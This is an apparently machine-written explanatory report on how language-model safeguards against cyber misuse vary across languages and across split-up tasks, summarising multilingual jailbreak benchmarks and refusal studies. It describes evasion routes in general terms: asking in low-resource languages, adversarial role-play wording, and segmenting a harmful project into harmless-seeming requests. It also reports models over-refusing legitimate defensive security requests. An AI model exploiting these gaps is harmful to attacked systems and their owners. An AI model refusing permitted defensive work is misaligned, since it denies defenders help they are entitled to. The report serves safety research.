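# How well language model safeguards against cyber misuse hold across languages and split-up tasks

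## What are a model's safeguards, and what does it mean for them to cover a request?

Large language models are AI systems that produce text and computer code in response to written instructions. Many also work as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Programmers and security staff use them to find and repair flaws in software, but the same abilities help people who want to break into it. Developers therefore add safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines misuse safeguards as technical interventions by developers that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions from a model. The term is also used more broadly to include non-technical measures, such as closing a customer's account.

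Researchers have found two recurring weaknesses in these safeguards. Developers build and test the safeguards mostly in English, and many safeguards check one request at a time.

### The layers, and what each one sees

Developers stack several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses, an approach usually called defence in depth. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes developers combining safeguards during training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards. Coverage depends most on how much information each safeguard receives.

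The first safeguard is refusal training, in which a developer writes a policy on what the model should and should not help with, gathers or generates examples that fit the policy, and trains the model on them. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes this process. The training gives the model itself a tendency to answer some requests and decline others. When the model replies, it receives the latest message and whatever earlier part of the conversation the developer's software passes along. It ordinarily has no access to the user's other conversations, and it cannot check who the user is.

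A classifier is a separate, usually smaller system that labels a request or an answer as harmful or harmless. A developer can use one classifier to check requests before they reach the model and another to check answers before they reach the user. Checking answers is useful because they contain whatever help the model gave, even if the user disguised the purpose of the request. A classifier typically checks a single exchange, or at most one conversation.

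A monitor checks a conversation, an agent's actions or an account over time, so it can detect patterns that no single message contains. How much it can detect depends partly on whether requests identify individual users. Many people use a model through another company's product, and the model's developer then sees that company's account, which may have thousands of users. *API safeguards tools*, a help page from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, suggests but does not require that such companies attach a scrambled ID for each user to their requests, which lets Anthropic trace a violation more precisely.

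Human investigators review the cases that the automated systems flag, look into the account's history and decide on consequences, up to a ban. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* also includes auditing the automated systems and settling edge cases in their job. Of all the safeguards, investigators have the most context on each case, but they handle the fewest cases and usually get involved after the model has answered.

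If a check wrongly flags a single request, the user loses one answer, but if it wrongly flags an account, the user may lose full access to the model for everything. For the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI began with checks on accounts and, according to its *Cyber Safety*, planned to move to checks on requests in most cases. Checks on requests are easier on legitimate users, but a check on one request does not take the rest of a project into account.

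Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes a common comparison of layered defences to slices of Swiss cheese, with each slice covering the holes in the others. Layers cover for each other only to the extent that they fail on different requests. Suppose refusal training and a classifier each miss one harmful request in ten. If their misses are unrelated, one harmful request in a hundred gets past both. If they miss the same requests, perhaps because developers trained both on mostly English text, one in ten still gets through and the classifier adds no protection.

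### Why cyber requests are hard to judge

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an intruder typically picks a target, finds a weakness in it, prepares and uses a way in, and then keeps that access to steal data or do damage. Security testers, whom organisations hire to attack their own systems, go through much the same stages, and developers look for the same weaknesses to repair them. Much of what these people ask a model for is therefore dual-use, meaning that it would serve legitimate work and an attack equally well. Whether a request is harmful depends on its purpose and on whose system is the target, and the request may not mention either. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) states that the requested code or analysis alone cannot establish whether a defender or an attacker is asking.

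*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three models from 2024 refused legitimate requests. The 2,390 requests came from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of them. The refusal rate was 30.5% for requests containing words typical of attacks, such as "exploit", and 11.2% for the rest.

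Most of the refusals fell on requests without flagged words, since only about one request in twenty appears to have contained any. Campbell and colleagues also trained simple predictors to guess which requests the models had refused. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a predictor that used a numerical summary of each request's meaning scored 0.827, while one that used only the flagged words and the students' claims of authorisation scored 0.572. The models seem to have learned to avoid requests close in meaning to attacks, rather than reacting to keywords, and defenders have to make such requests in their work.

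Telling the models about a legitimate purpose did not reduce refusals. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students mentioned that they were authorised or taking part in a competition, compared with 11.6% of other requests. When the researchers removed those mentions but kept the tasks the same, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. There is good reason to give such claims little weight, since anyone can type them, but it is harder to justify treating them as a sign of guilt.

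Researchers disagree about what follows. Campbell and colleagues want safeguards that reason about the user's intent, with more of the conversation to go on. Linder and colleagues think that a developer cannot reliably read intent from a request, because malicious users hide it, and that the decision should rest on technical content. They found three leading models that refused one request and complied with another that asked for identical actions, purely because the opening words differed. Their alternative rates each request on

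- how much of an attack the answer would carry out,
- how much harm that attack could do,
- how much expertise the answer supplies,
- how much it would help a defender, and
- how often legitimate users ask for such a thing.

Linder and colleagues have the stronger argument for a single message, since an honest tester and a liar can send the same words. The intent that Campbell and colleagues want to assess shows, if at all, over a longer conversation or in facts about the account.

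Content is also hard to judge. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 430 tasks built around known software flaws. Each task has three phases, which are explaining the flaw, demonstrating that it is real, and turning it into a working attack. The benchmark treats explanations as safe and attacks as risky. Demonstrations fall in between, so three security experts rated each one on a four-level scale of how little work would remain before someone could misuse the result. Even with detailed instructions, any two experts gave the same score in only 52.5% of comparisons, and agreed on whether the request was risky at all in only 82.4%.

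The scale tracks a real difference between safe and risky help. When the researchers gave two models a finished demonstration from the top level and asked for the full attack, one model's successes rose from 15 to 26 out of 27 and the other's from 21 to 26. Still, developers should not expect a classifier to separate the two kinds of help more cleanly than the people who label its training data.

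### Two coverage gaps

A safeguard covers a request if it handles that request as reliably as the requests its developers mainly used to build and test it. A coverage gap is a class of harmful requests that the safeguard handles less reliably. Because this definition is relative, a safeguard that misses a tenth of harmful requests in every language is unreliable but has no language gap. To show a gap, a researcher has to keep the harm constant and change something else, such as the language.

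Language is the better studied of the two gaps. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and concluded that safety training in English does not transfer reliably to other languages. Most of the training methods depend on large sets of annotated examples, which do not exist for most languages.

Researchers sort languages by how much text is available for training models. Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, use three groups. High-resource languages include English, Spanish and Mandarin Chinese. The middle group includes Arabic, Hindi and Korean. Low-resource languages, which have very little text or none, make up the great majority of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. Only about 5% of people speak English natively, but it accounts for nearly half of all web content. Other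 major languages have roughly a tenth as much.

*The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the number of speakers is a poor guide to which group a language falls into; history and access to technology matter more. It adds that the datasets used to teach models to follow instructions are almost entirely in English.

*The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) examined 150 papers and found little agreement on what makes a language low-resource. The most common criterion was a lack of data, but papers differed over which kind of data, and some used the number of native speakers or the lack of software tools. Two studies of "low-resource languages" may therefore have tested quite different languages.

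The other gap comes from task decomposition, which means dividing a project into smaller requests. Programmers and others do this every day without meaning to evade a safeguard. In a harmful project, though, each request may look harmless on its own, and the danger comes from combining them. Linder and colleagues call this request segmentation and concede that their framework alone does not stop it. A developer could rate every request correctly and still miss a serious attack.

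A harmful request in a poorly covered language is still harmful on its face. A careful reader who knew the language would refuse it, so the safeguard only has to recognise it. The same reader, shown one part of a decomposed project, might be right to help. Better training data could in principle fix the language gap in a classifier that reads single messages, but it could not fix the decomposition gap without making the classifier block ordinary work, because the evidence it needs is in other messages. The gaps can also overlap, since a monitor that reads a whole session still has to understand its language.

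### How researchers measure coverage

Studies of safeguards mostly report one or more of four rates.

| Measure | What it counts | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Share of requests that the model declines | High is good for harmful requests and bad for legitimate ones |
| False refusal rate | Share of legitimate requests that the model declines | Lower is better, provided that the model still declines harmful requests |
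| Acceptability rate | Share of answers that a human or automated judge finds acceptable under the test's safety rules | An answer can be acceptable without being a refusal |
| Pass rate | Share of test cases, often an agent's complete runs, that meet the test's criteria | Comparable only between tests with the same criteria |

Even refusals can be counted in different ways. Campbell and colleagues searched the models' replies for telltale phrases and counted flat refusals, deflections and vague generic advice in one total. A study that counted only flat refusals would get a lower refusal rate from the same replies.

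A refusal rate on harmful requests also means little without the false refusal rate, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly. In tests by Saebo and colleagues, five of seven models offered only as a service refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones.

The same precaution applies to comparisons across languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) measured refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately in each language, because a fall in refusals might only mean the model had become worse at following instructions in general.

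A low refusal rate does not show that the model gave useful help. It may have misinterpreted the request, gone off topic or written code that does not run, especially in a language it handles poorly. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that tests based on free-form answers often fail to separate safety results from basic grammatical failure. Peppin and colleagues reproduce results from 2024 in which GPT-4, now an old model, gave more harmful answers and more irrelevant ones in lower-resource languages.

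The only way to tell whether a model helped is to check what it produced. Saebo and colleagues did this for the tasks in their benchmark where a program could verify success. The models that rarely refused were the most successful in the study, and they completed 59% to 64% of the risky tasks. Someone who looked only at their refusal rates would have counted more than a third of those tasks as help when the models had not completed them. Refusal counts can also miss real help, because a reply can open with a refusal and then assist, and a count based on telltale phrases will still record it as a refusal.

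## Do models refuse harmful requests less often in languages other than English?

In 2023, research groups led by Yue Deng and Zheng-Xin Yong each found that models of the GPT-4 generation gave harmful answers several times more often to requests in low-resource languages than to requests in English. Deng's group published its test as MultiJail, which researchers still use widely. It contains 315 requests covering 18 kinds of harm, each in English and nine other languages.

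Among newer models, small ones that anyone can download and run still refuse far fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages than in English. For most leading commercial models, the gap has nearly closed on MultiJail, and some models now give harmful answers more often in English than in any other language.

### The 2023 test on newer models

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI and South Korea's AI Safety Institute, repeated MultiJail on 13 models. Across all 13, 24.5% of answers in low-resource languages were unsafe, compared with 22.2% in high-resource languages.

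Few of the models are close to that 2.3-point average. For eight, the difference ranged from almost exactly zero to 1.5 points in favour of low-resource languages. These include all four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which stayed within half a point. Lee and colleagues write that every model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stayed within one point, but they list a 2.8-point gap for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, account for nearly all of the average. One is a large model with a gap of 8.8 points, and the others are small models from 2024 with gaps of 9.4 and 17.4 points. Without those three, the average gap is slightly below zero.

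A small gap does not mean strong safeguards. More than a fifth of the answers were unsafe in both groups of languages.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, used the same prompts on a larger scale. They tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, most of them at four settings for how much answers vary between attempts, which made 61 configurations. They asked each configuration for ten answers to every prompt, 1.9 million in all. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 2.3% to 28.1% across configurations.

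English had the most unsafe answers in 22 of the 61 configurations, but 16 of those were configurations of Grok and four were of DeepSeek. GPT models often gave the most unsafe answers in a low-resource language, consistent with the 2023 results. On a second set of prompts, though, English had the most unsafe answers in 22 of 53 configurations, and eight of those were GPT configurations.

Failure to understand the question seems to explain little of why the models appeared safer in low-resource languages. Zhang and colleagues checked this for Grok, the only family that showed signs of misunderstanding, and found it in only 2.2% of answers. Correcting for those answers changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point, and the rate in English was still six to nine points higher than in low-resource languages. Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for the reversal, but suggest that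 developers may have balanced helpfulness and safety differently.

They also found that answers were less consistent in low-resource languages, where more prompts drew a refusal on some attempts and an unsafe answer on others. A test that uses each prompt only once, as most of the studies below did, will miss this.

### Small models have larger gaps

The largest differences are in models that fit on a single computer. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* covers three open-weight models from 2024 with seven to nine billion parameters, the numbers set during training. The researchers sorted 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. High-resource languages each make up more than 1% of the archive, and low-resource languages each make up less than 0.1%. The researchers gave every model 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests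 in each language.

On average, the three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in the seven medium-resource languages and 43.9% in the six low-resource languages. They refused harmless requests much less often in all three groups, averaging 9.8% in the low-resource languages. One model refused 70.3% of harmful requests in the low-resource languages, while the other two refused about 30%.

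Of the 44-point fall, 35 points come between the medium and low groups. A developer who tested these models only in languages with a fair amount of text would have found a nine-point gap and might have considered it tolerable.

The best evidence that model size matters comes from Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They tested two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with eight and 70 billion parameters, on 1,400 harmful requests in each of 12 European languages. The smaller version gave harmful answers to 2.0% of requests in high-resource languages and 18.5% in low-resource ones. The larger version did so for 1.6% and 4.4%. Because Meta made both, the comparison removes many of the differences between companies' safety training.

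Model size explains only part of the gap. The large open-weight model with a gap of 8.8 points in the MultiJail repeat has far more parameters than either version of Llama 3.1, and other models of its class had no gap. Developers' choices about safety training presumably matter too.

Papers also differ on which languages are low-resource. Krasnodębska and colleagues count Polish as low-resource, while *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* counts it as high-resource. The 4.4% for the larger Llama model comes from European languages with a good deal of text, so it is weak evidence about languages with hardly any. Even within the European low-resource group, the smaller model's rate of harmful answers ranged from about 2% to 35%.

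### What models do when they do not refuse

*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) tested the three small models from the 23-language study and a fourth model of similar size on 100 harmful requests in English and Somali. The models refused 83% to 100% of the requests in English and 5% to 60% in Somali.

Dahir then sorted the answers that were not refusals. Of the 400 answers in Somali, 97 were refusals, 30 complied with the request and 273 were unclear (off topic, incoherent or in the wrong language). In English, 379 were refusals, 21 complied and none were unclear. Somali therefore had 282 fewer refusals than English and nine more answers that complied.

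When Dahir, a native speaker, reread those 30 answers, he found only nine coherent passages in Somali. All nine came from the model that refused most often in Somali. This seems to be because it knew the language better than the others. It gave helpful answers to 32% of 50 harmless requests in Somali, compared with 2% or less for the other three models.

So a model's poor command of a language can limit the harm from its weak refusals. That protection would shrink as the model got better at the language, unless its refusals improved too. The Somali results may understate the models' abilities, because Dahir ran compressed versions of three of them.

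A low rate of harmful answers does not always mean that models are refusing harmful requests. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) audits the answers that ten models gave to harmful requests when they did not use an available tool. Only 2.0% of those answers were harmful. But among the models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, refusals made up only 65.5% of the answers in one low-resource language and 54.1% in another. Some of the apparent safety came from models that could not understand the request or answer in its language.

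The smaller Llama 3.1 model appears in four of these studies, which allows a rough comparison of refusals with harmful answers.

| Study | What the researchers counted | English or high-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* | Refusals | 83.5% | 32.5% |
| Dahir | Refusals | 100% | 7% |
| Dahir | Answers that complied | 0% | 12% |
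| Krasnodębska and colleagues | Harmful answers | 2.0% | 18.5% |
| Lee and colleagues | Unsafe answers | Listed only as a difference | 17.4 points higher |

Refusals fell by 51 and 93 points, but harmful answers rose by only 12 to 17. The studies used different prompts and languages, so the exact figures are not comparable. The studies still show that the gap in refusals can be several times larger than the gap in harmful answers, and that the gap in harmful answers is real, at least for this model.

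### What human graders found in ten languages

Most of these studies used another language model to grade the answers. In an exercise led by Singapore, government AI institutes and offices from eight countries and the European Union had human annotators check the automated grades and overrule those they disagreed with. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, which are attempts to persuade or trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

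An answer counted as acceptable if it was both safe and relevant. The average share of acceptable answers was 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other. The models generally did slightly worse in languages other than English, including some with plenty of text, but stayed within about 10 to 15 percentage points of their English scores. They gave more irrelevant or meaningless answers in lower-resource languages, so some of the gap is probably due to lower competence in those languages.

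Safeguards worked best against intellectual property violations and worst against jailbreaks. In three languages, at least one model gave acceptable answers to jailbreaks only about half the time.

On privacy, the share of acceptable answers in English was about 8 percentage points below that of the best other language for one model and about 14 points below for the other. Comparing one language with the best of nine exaggerates the difference somewhat. But the graders noticed a recurring fault in the English answers, which warned about privacy and then gave the information anyway. The same fault appeared in several other languages.

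The Canadian team, which annotated Cantonese, found that when a model answered a request acceptably in only one of the two languages, that language was as likely to be Cantonese as English. A model can therefore have the same average score in two languages and still fail on different requests in each.

Vij and colleagues present these results as indicative. They come from one run per language, most languages had few annotators, and both models are now old. The main aim of the exercise was to work out how governments could test models together.

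### Languages that developers seldom report on

The reassuring results for commercial models come mostly from languages with a fair amount of available text. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of part of Anthropic's safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a harmless response rate of 97.84% on requests that break the company's rules. The rate differed minimally between seven languages, none of which is low-resource (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian).

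Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports multilingual safety as a single figure, the change from the previous model across all languages combined. This figure shows that safety did not get worse overall, but not whether the model is less safe in some languages than in English.

MultiJail includes three low-resource languages, but only one of them is among the six in the 23-language study's low-resource group. The gap could therefore close on MultiJail and still remain in other languages.

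Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in Hausa, Igala, Igbo and Yoruba, four West African languages that safety researchers had mostly ignored. The model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English and between 35% and 55% in the other four languages. If language caused all of that difference, the gap would be much larger than any that Lee and colleagues found on MultiJail.

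This result is a good reason to test commercial models properly in these languages, but it is weak evidence of how large the gap is. The test has only 14 prompts for each language, so a single answer shifts a refusal rate by seven points. Faruna identified refusals mainly by searching for English phrases, so a refusal written in Hausa could count as compliance. The English prompts were also blunt, while the others put the same aim in a story or a cultural setting. Faruna argues that language is the main factor, but the 90% figure comes only from the blunt prompts.

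### Plain requests and adversarial ones

The main experiment in *ROK-FORTRESS* shows how much the wording of a prompt can change the answer. It uses 1,235 tasks on weapons, political violence, crime and the leaking of sensitive information. Each task has an adversarial prompt, which combines a harmful request with a tactic such as role play or an emotional appeal. Professional translators produced Korean versions of the prompts. For prompts that mention particular places or institutions, they also produced versions that replaced the American setting with a Korean one, which let Lee and colleagues separate the effect of language from the effect of setting.

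The score measured both whether a model refused and how much harmful content its answers contained. Each task had up to seven yes-or-no questions about specific harmful content, and three language models voted on whether an answer contained it. A refusal scored zero. Any other answer scored the share of questions with a "yes", with the most dangerous content counting three times as much as the least dangerous. A model's overall score, from 0 to 100, was its average over all tasks.

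Across 14 models, this score was about 10 points lower in Korean than in English, with 12 of the models scoring lower in Korean. Moving the setting from the United States to Korea lowered the score by about another four points. More frequent refusals in Korean explain part of the language difference, but when Lee and colleagues excluded refusals, the remaining answers were still less harmful in Korean for 12 models. Human graders also gave lower scores in Korean on a sample of 97 tasks, although the difference was statistically significant for only two of the five models they checked.

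Lee and colleagues considered whether the score was lower in Korean because translation had weakened the attacks. The people who wrote the prompts had refined them in English, against American models, until they worked. A tactic that depends on tone or a cultural reference can become less effective when translated. If that explains the lower score, the models' safeguards might be no better in Korean than in English.

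When the researchers removed the tactics and made each harmful request in one or two plain sentences, average compliance fell to 9.6% and the difference between the languages shrank to 0.9 percentage points. But the two types of model differed in opposite directions. Compliance was 4.5 percentage points lower in Korean than in English for the closed models, which users can reach only as a service, and 6.0 points higher for the five general-purpose open-weight models. With the adversarial prompts, harm scores had been lower in Korean for both types, by 4.0 points for closed models and 13.7 for open-weight models.

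The open-weight models' apparent safety in Korean therefore depended on the adversarial wording, while the closed models' did not. The closed models' developers seem to have trained them in a way that makes them more cautious in Korean, but not necessarily better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, since they also refused more harmless requests. Of the four models from Korean developers, two complied noticeably less in Korean and two showed almost no difference.

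Differences in prompt wording and model choice explain much of the disagreement between the studies. Most researchers who found weaker safeguards outside English used plain requests and open-weight models, and Lee and colleagues found the same when they used that combination. Their headline result, however, comes from prompts tuned for English. The West African benchmark has the opposite imbalance, because its elaborately worded prompts were the ones not in English. To isolate the effect of language, researchers need to use the same kind of wording in both languages, and preferably test plain and adversarial prompts in each.

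Korean is also a medium-resource language by most definitions, so the closest comparison in the 23-language study is the nine-point fall in refusals between the high and medium groups. The Korean results don't contradict the much larger fall in the low group.

An average is also a poor guide to how a model will respond to a particular request. Lee and colleagues examined 1,048 cases in which the same model reacted differently to the English and Korean versions of a prompt. The model complied in English and refused in Korean in 68% of them, and did the reverse in 32%. Even where models are safer in Korean on average, they have failures in Korean that a test in English would not find.

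### Faults in the prompts

Researchers who compare languages usually have to translate their test requests from English, because most safety datasets are only in English (113 of 144 in a survey cited by Krasnodębska and colleagues). A bad translation can turn a harmful request into a harmless or meaningless one. Researchers may then mistake a harmless answer for an unsafe one, or count a model as safe when it declined because the request made no sense.

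Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers of three languages to rate the translations in MultiJail. Of 945 prompts, 40 were poor or unintelligible and another 66 had noticeable problems. One of the worst translations changed a request about stealing a car into one about warming up a car.

To estimate how much this matters, they borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. Examiners use it to work out whether a pupil failed a question because the pupil was weak or because the question was hard. Here the models take the place of pupils and the prompts take the place of questions. The probability of a safe answer depends on

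- how safe the model is in general, with an adjustment for the language,
- how hard the prompt is in English,
- how much harder or easier the language makes every prompt, and
- how much harder or easier this prompt is in this language than the other terms predict.

A mistranslation would show up in the last term, but translation quality explained only about 1% of that term's variation. Bad translations produced some of the most extreme cases, including six severe errors, but they do not explain the general pattern.

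Even a well-translated prompt can be flawed. Native speakers reviewed 30 well-translated prompts with extreme results and found a cultural mismatch in 12. Some referred to American institutions or slurs that mean little elsewhere. Others sounded less threatening or less specific than in English. Thirty prompts are too few to show how common this is, and Zhang and colleagues treat it as one plausible cause among several.

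An automated grader rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 original English prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals from misusing a credit card. If a model is more cautious in some languages than in others, the test will count its refusals of these prompts as better protection. Such prompts may also partly explain why more than a fifth of the answers in the repeat by Lee and colleagues counted as unsafe.

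### How much of this concerns cyber attacks

Very little of this evidence concerns cyber misuse. The West African benchmark has no cyber prompts. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, 98 of the 1,235 tasks belong to a group on privacy and scams that includes cybercrime. The jailbreak prompts in the institutes' exercise came from a cybersecurity benchmark by Meta, but they test whether someone can override a model's instructions or get it to reveal a password, not whether it will help someone break into a computer.

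Of the 100 prompt pairs in the Somali benchmark, 15 concern cyber misuse. On these, the four models' average refusal rate was 70 percentage points lower in Somali than in English, near the middle of the 53 to 80 point range across the seven kinds of harm. This figure is only a rough guide because it rests on so few prompts. As with the other Somali results, when a model refused in English but not in Somali, its Somali answer was often unclear.

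A model that is less likely to refuse openly harmful requests in some language is probably also less likely to refuse openly harmful cyber requests in that language. When Zhang and colleagues analysed which prompts models refused, a single underlying factor accounted for most of the pattern in MultiJail. Models that refused one kind of harm generally refused the others too. The evidence was weaker in their second set of prompts, where the same factor only just passed their threshold.

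Nearly all the harmful prompts in these studies make their aim fairly plain, so the results may not apply to dual-use requests. Campbell and colleagues found that models seem to judge dual-use requests by how close they are in meaning to an attack. If models judge this less reliably in another language, they could help more attackers, refuse more defenders, or both. Tests that use only openly harmful prompts cannot distinguish between these outcomes.

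## Why would a refusal learned in one language fail in another?

A model that refuses a harmful request in English may answer it in another language for one of two reasons. It may not recognise the harm, which researchers call a representation failure because the model's internal representation of the text lacks the relevant information. Or it may recognise the harm but not act on it, which they call an action failure. The two look the same to a user but need different repairs. A model that can't recognise harm in a language has to learn more of the language, from text that may not exist, while one that already recognises the harm may need only a small adjustment.

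When a model fails to refuse an openly harmful request in another language, the evidence mostly suggests that it recognizes the harm but doesn't act on it. Models also seem to be weak at recognizing harm in the languages with the least training text, and in harmful requests that resemble harmless ones.

### Training data and reward models

Developers pre-train a language model on a vast amount of text, then add safety training. In a common form of safety training, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model cannot distinguish a refusal from a harmful answer in some language, the training gives no useful guidance in that language. Nearly all open reward models learned from preferences in high-resource languages, according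 to *Relic* (2025).

Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, reviewed 207 studies and argue that this is a main cause of the language gap. They report that reward models pick the better of two answers only 49–50% of the time in low-resource languages, no better than chance. They conclude that developers should build safety into pre-training, because safety training added later cannot work in these languages. However, only 18 of the studies meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages, and Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that the 49–50% figure comes mainly from one study and needs replication.

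*The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) trained a reward model on machine-translated preferences, using a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The reward model was right 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones. A variant scored 65.9% and 49.9%. Because the reward model performed poorly even in high-resource languages, these results are weak evidence of how a good one would perform.

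*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) tested much stronger reward models in 23 languages other than English. The ten best picked the better answer between 68% and 84% of the time. On safety questions, they were on average about six percentage points less accurate than in English. Lucas and colleagues also cite this study for the near-chance figure, but the study cannot support that figure because, as *Lost in Translation* (2026) points out, none of the languages in the benchmark counts as low-resource.

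Poor reward models also cannot explain the whole gap. Before any safety training, 77.4% of Llama 2's relevant answers were harmful in high-resource languages and 80.4% in low-resource ones. After Meta's safety training, the figures were 35.6% and 57.0%, so most of the gap appeared during that training. But Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained the model directly on examples of good answers, without a reward model. Harmful answers fell by 20 percentage points in high-resource languages and by 10 in low-resource ones, even though the examples covered both groups.

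Shen and colleagues suspect that the underlying cause is a lack of pre-training text, but their own test gives this idea little support. They repeated the training on a version of Llama 2 with extra pre-training on multilingual text. Harmful answers fell by a further 2.4 points in both groups of languages, so the gap between the groups stayed at about 13 points.

### A score for harmfulness

Researchers can test the two explanations more directly by looking inside a model. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, by Rashad Aziz, Ikhlasul Akmal Hanif and Fajri Koto, is the 23-language study in which models refused harmful requests half as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. It also checked whether the activations still carried information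 about harm when the models failed to refuse.

They took the activations at the last word fragment of each prompt, in one chosen layer, and averaged them separately for harmful and harmless prompts. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

*v* = (*μ*<sub>harmful</sub> − *μ*<sub>harmless</sub>) / ‖*μ*<sub>harmful</sub> − *μ*<sub>harmless</sub>‖

The harmfulness score of a prompt is the projection of its activations *h*(*x*) onto that direction, or how far they lie along it:

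*s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *v*

Aziz and colleagues calculated the direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in the other 13. They then measured the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 if the score is useless and 1 if it separates the two kinds of prompt perfectly. This probability was above 0.85 in most languages and well above 0.5 in all of them, including languages in which the models rarely refused. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average, so fewer reached the range in which the models usually refuse.

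A model can have the information that a prompt is harmful and still fail to refuse it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model refuses any prompt that scores above 5. Harmful prompts average 8 in English and 4 in another language, while harmless prompts average 1 in English and 0 in the other language. Scores in each group are spread evenly within two points of its average.

| | English | Other language |
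|---|---|---|
| Scores of harmful prompts | 6 to 10 | 2 to 6 |
| Scores of harmless prompts | −1 to 3 | −2 to 2 |
| Harmful prompts refused with a threshold of 5 | 100% | 25% |
| Harmless prompts refused with a threshold of 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful prompts refused with a threshold of 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless prompts refused with a threshold of 2 | 25% | 0% |

In the other language, the model fails to refuse three-quarters of harmful prompts because its refusal threshold suits English, even though every harmful prompt scores at least as high as every harmless one. Lowering the threshold to 2 fixes this. In English, the same change would make the model refuse a quarter of harmless prompts, so each language needs its own threshold.

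Real models have no explicit threshold, so Aziz and colleagues also tested whether the direction affects what a model does. Pushing the activations further along it increased refusals in low-resource languages, though the models still did not refuse some harmful prompts. Lower-resource languages needed a bigger push, as one would expect if their prompts started with lower scores.

### How well recalibration works

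Aziz and colleagues used this to build a fix that doesn't require retraining the model. They trained a simple classifier on activations from the high-resource languages, then adjusted it for each low-resource language using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. If the classifier labels a prompt harmful, the method pushes the model towards refusing. Otherwise, it is designed to prevent a false refusal.

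With the repair method, the refusal rate was 54.5 percentage points higher on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, averaged over three models and six low-resource languages. Two existing methods, given the same examples, produced differences of 33.6 and 6.8 points.

Comparing the repair with the two rival methods makes it look better than it is, because one achieved nothing overall and the other made the models much worse by causing them to refuse more than half of harmless prompts. The improvement that matters is over the unmodified models, whose average in low-resource languages rose from about 34 points to 54.5 with the repair. The unmodified models averaged about 87 points in high-resource languages, so the repair closed a little under two-fifths of the gap. The repaired models still failed to refuse about a third of harmful prompts in low-resource languages.

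Without any examples from the low-resource languages, the method helped Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 but made Llama 3.1 worse, cutting its difference from 26.6 to 19.0 points. With the 32 examples of each kind, Llama's difference rose to 41.5 points.

The models also differed in why some harmful prompts still got through. In Gemma, the classifier had wrongly labelled 94% of these prompts harmless, so a better classifier or threshold might catch them. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly labelled 68% of them harmful, but the model answered anyway. Llama's failures were split about evenly between these two causes. A misplaced threshold therefore accounts for much of the problem in Gemma, but Qwen also has a fault between the harm signal and the refusal.

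Most of the prompts were machine translations, but the repair also worked on prompts that native speakers had written or edited in five varieties of Indonesian and related languages. Refusals of harmful prompts rose by 44 to 74 points. The absolute refusal rates are probably somewhat too high. People who checked 600 of the automated grader's decisions disagreed with 45, and in 32 of those the grader had counted an answer as a refusal when it was not. Aziz and colleagues do not claim that the repair withstands prompts designed to defeat it.

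### Harmful requests that resemble harmless ones

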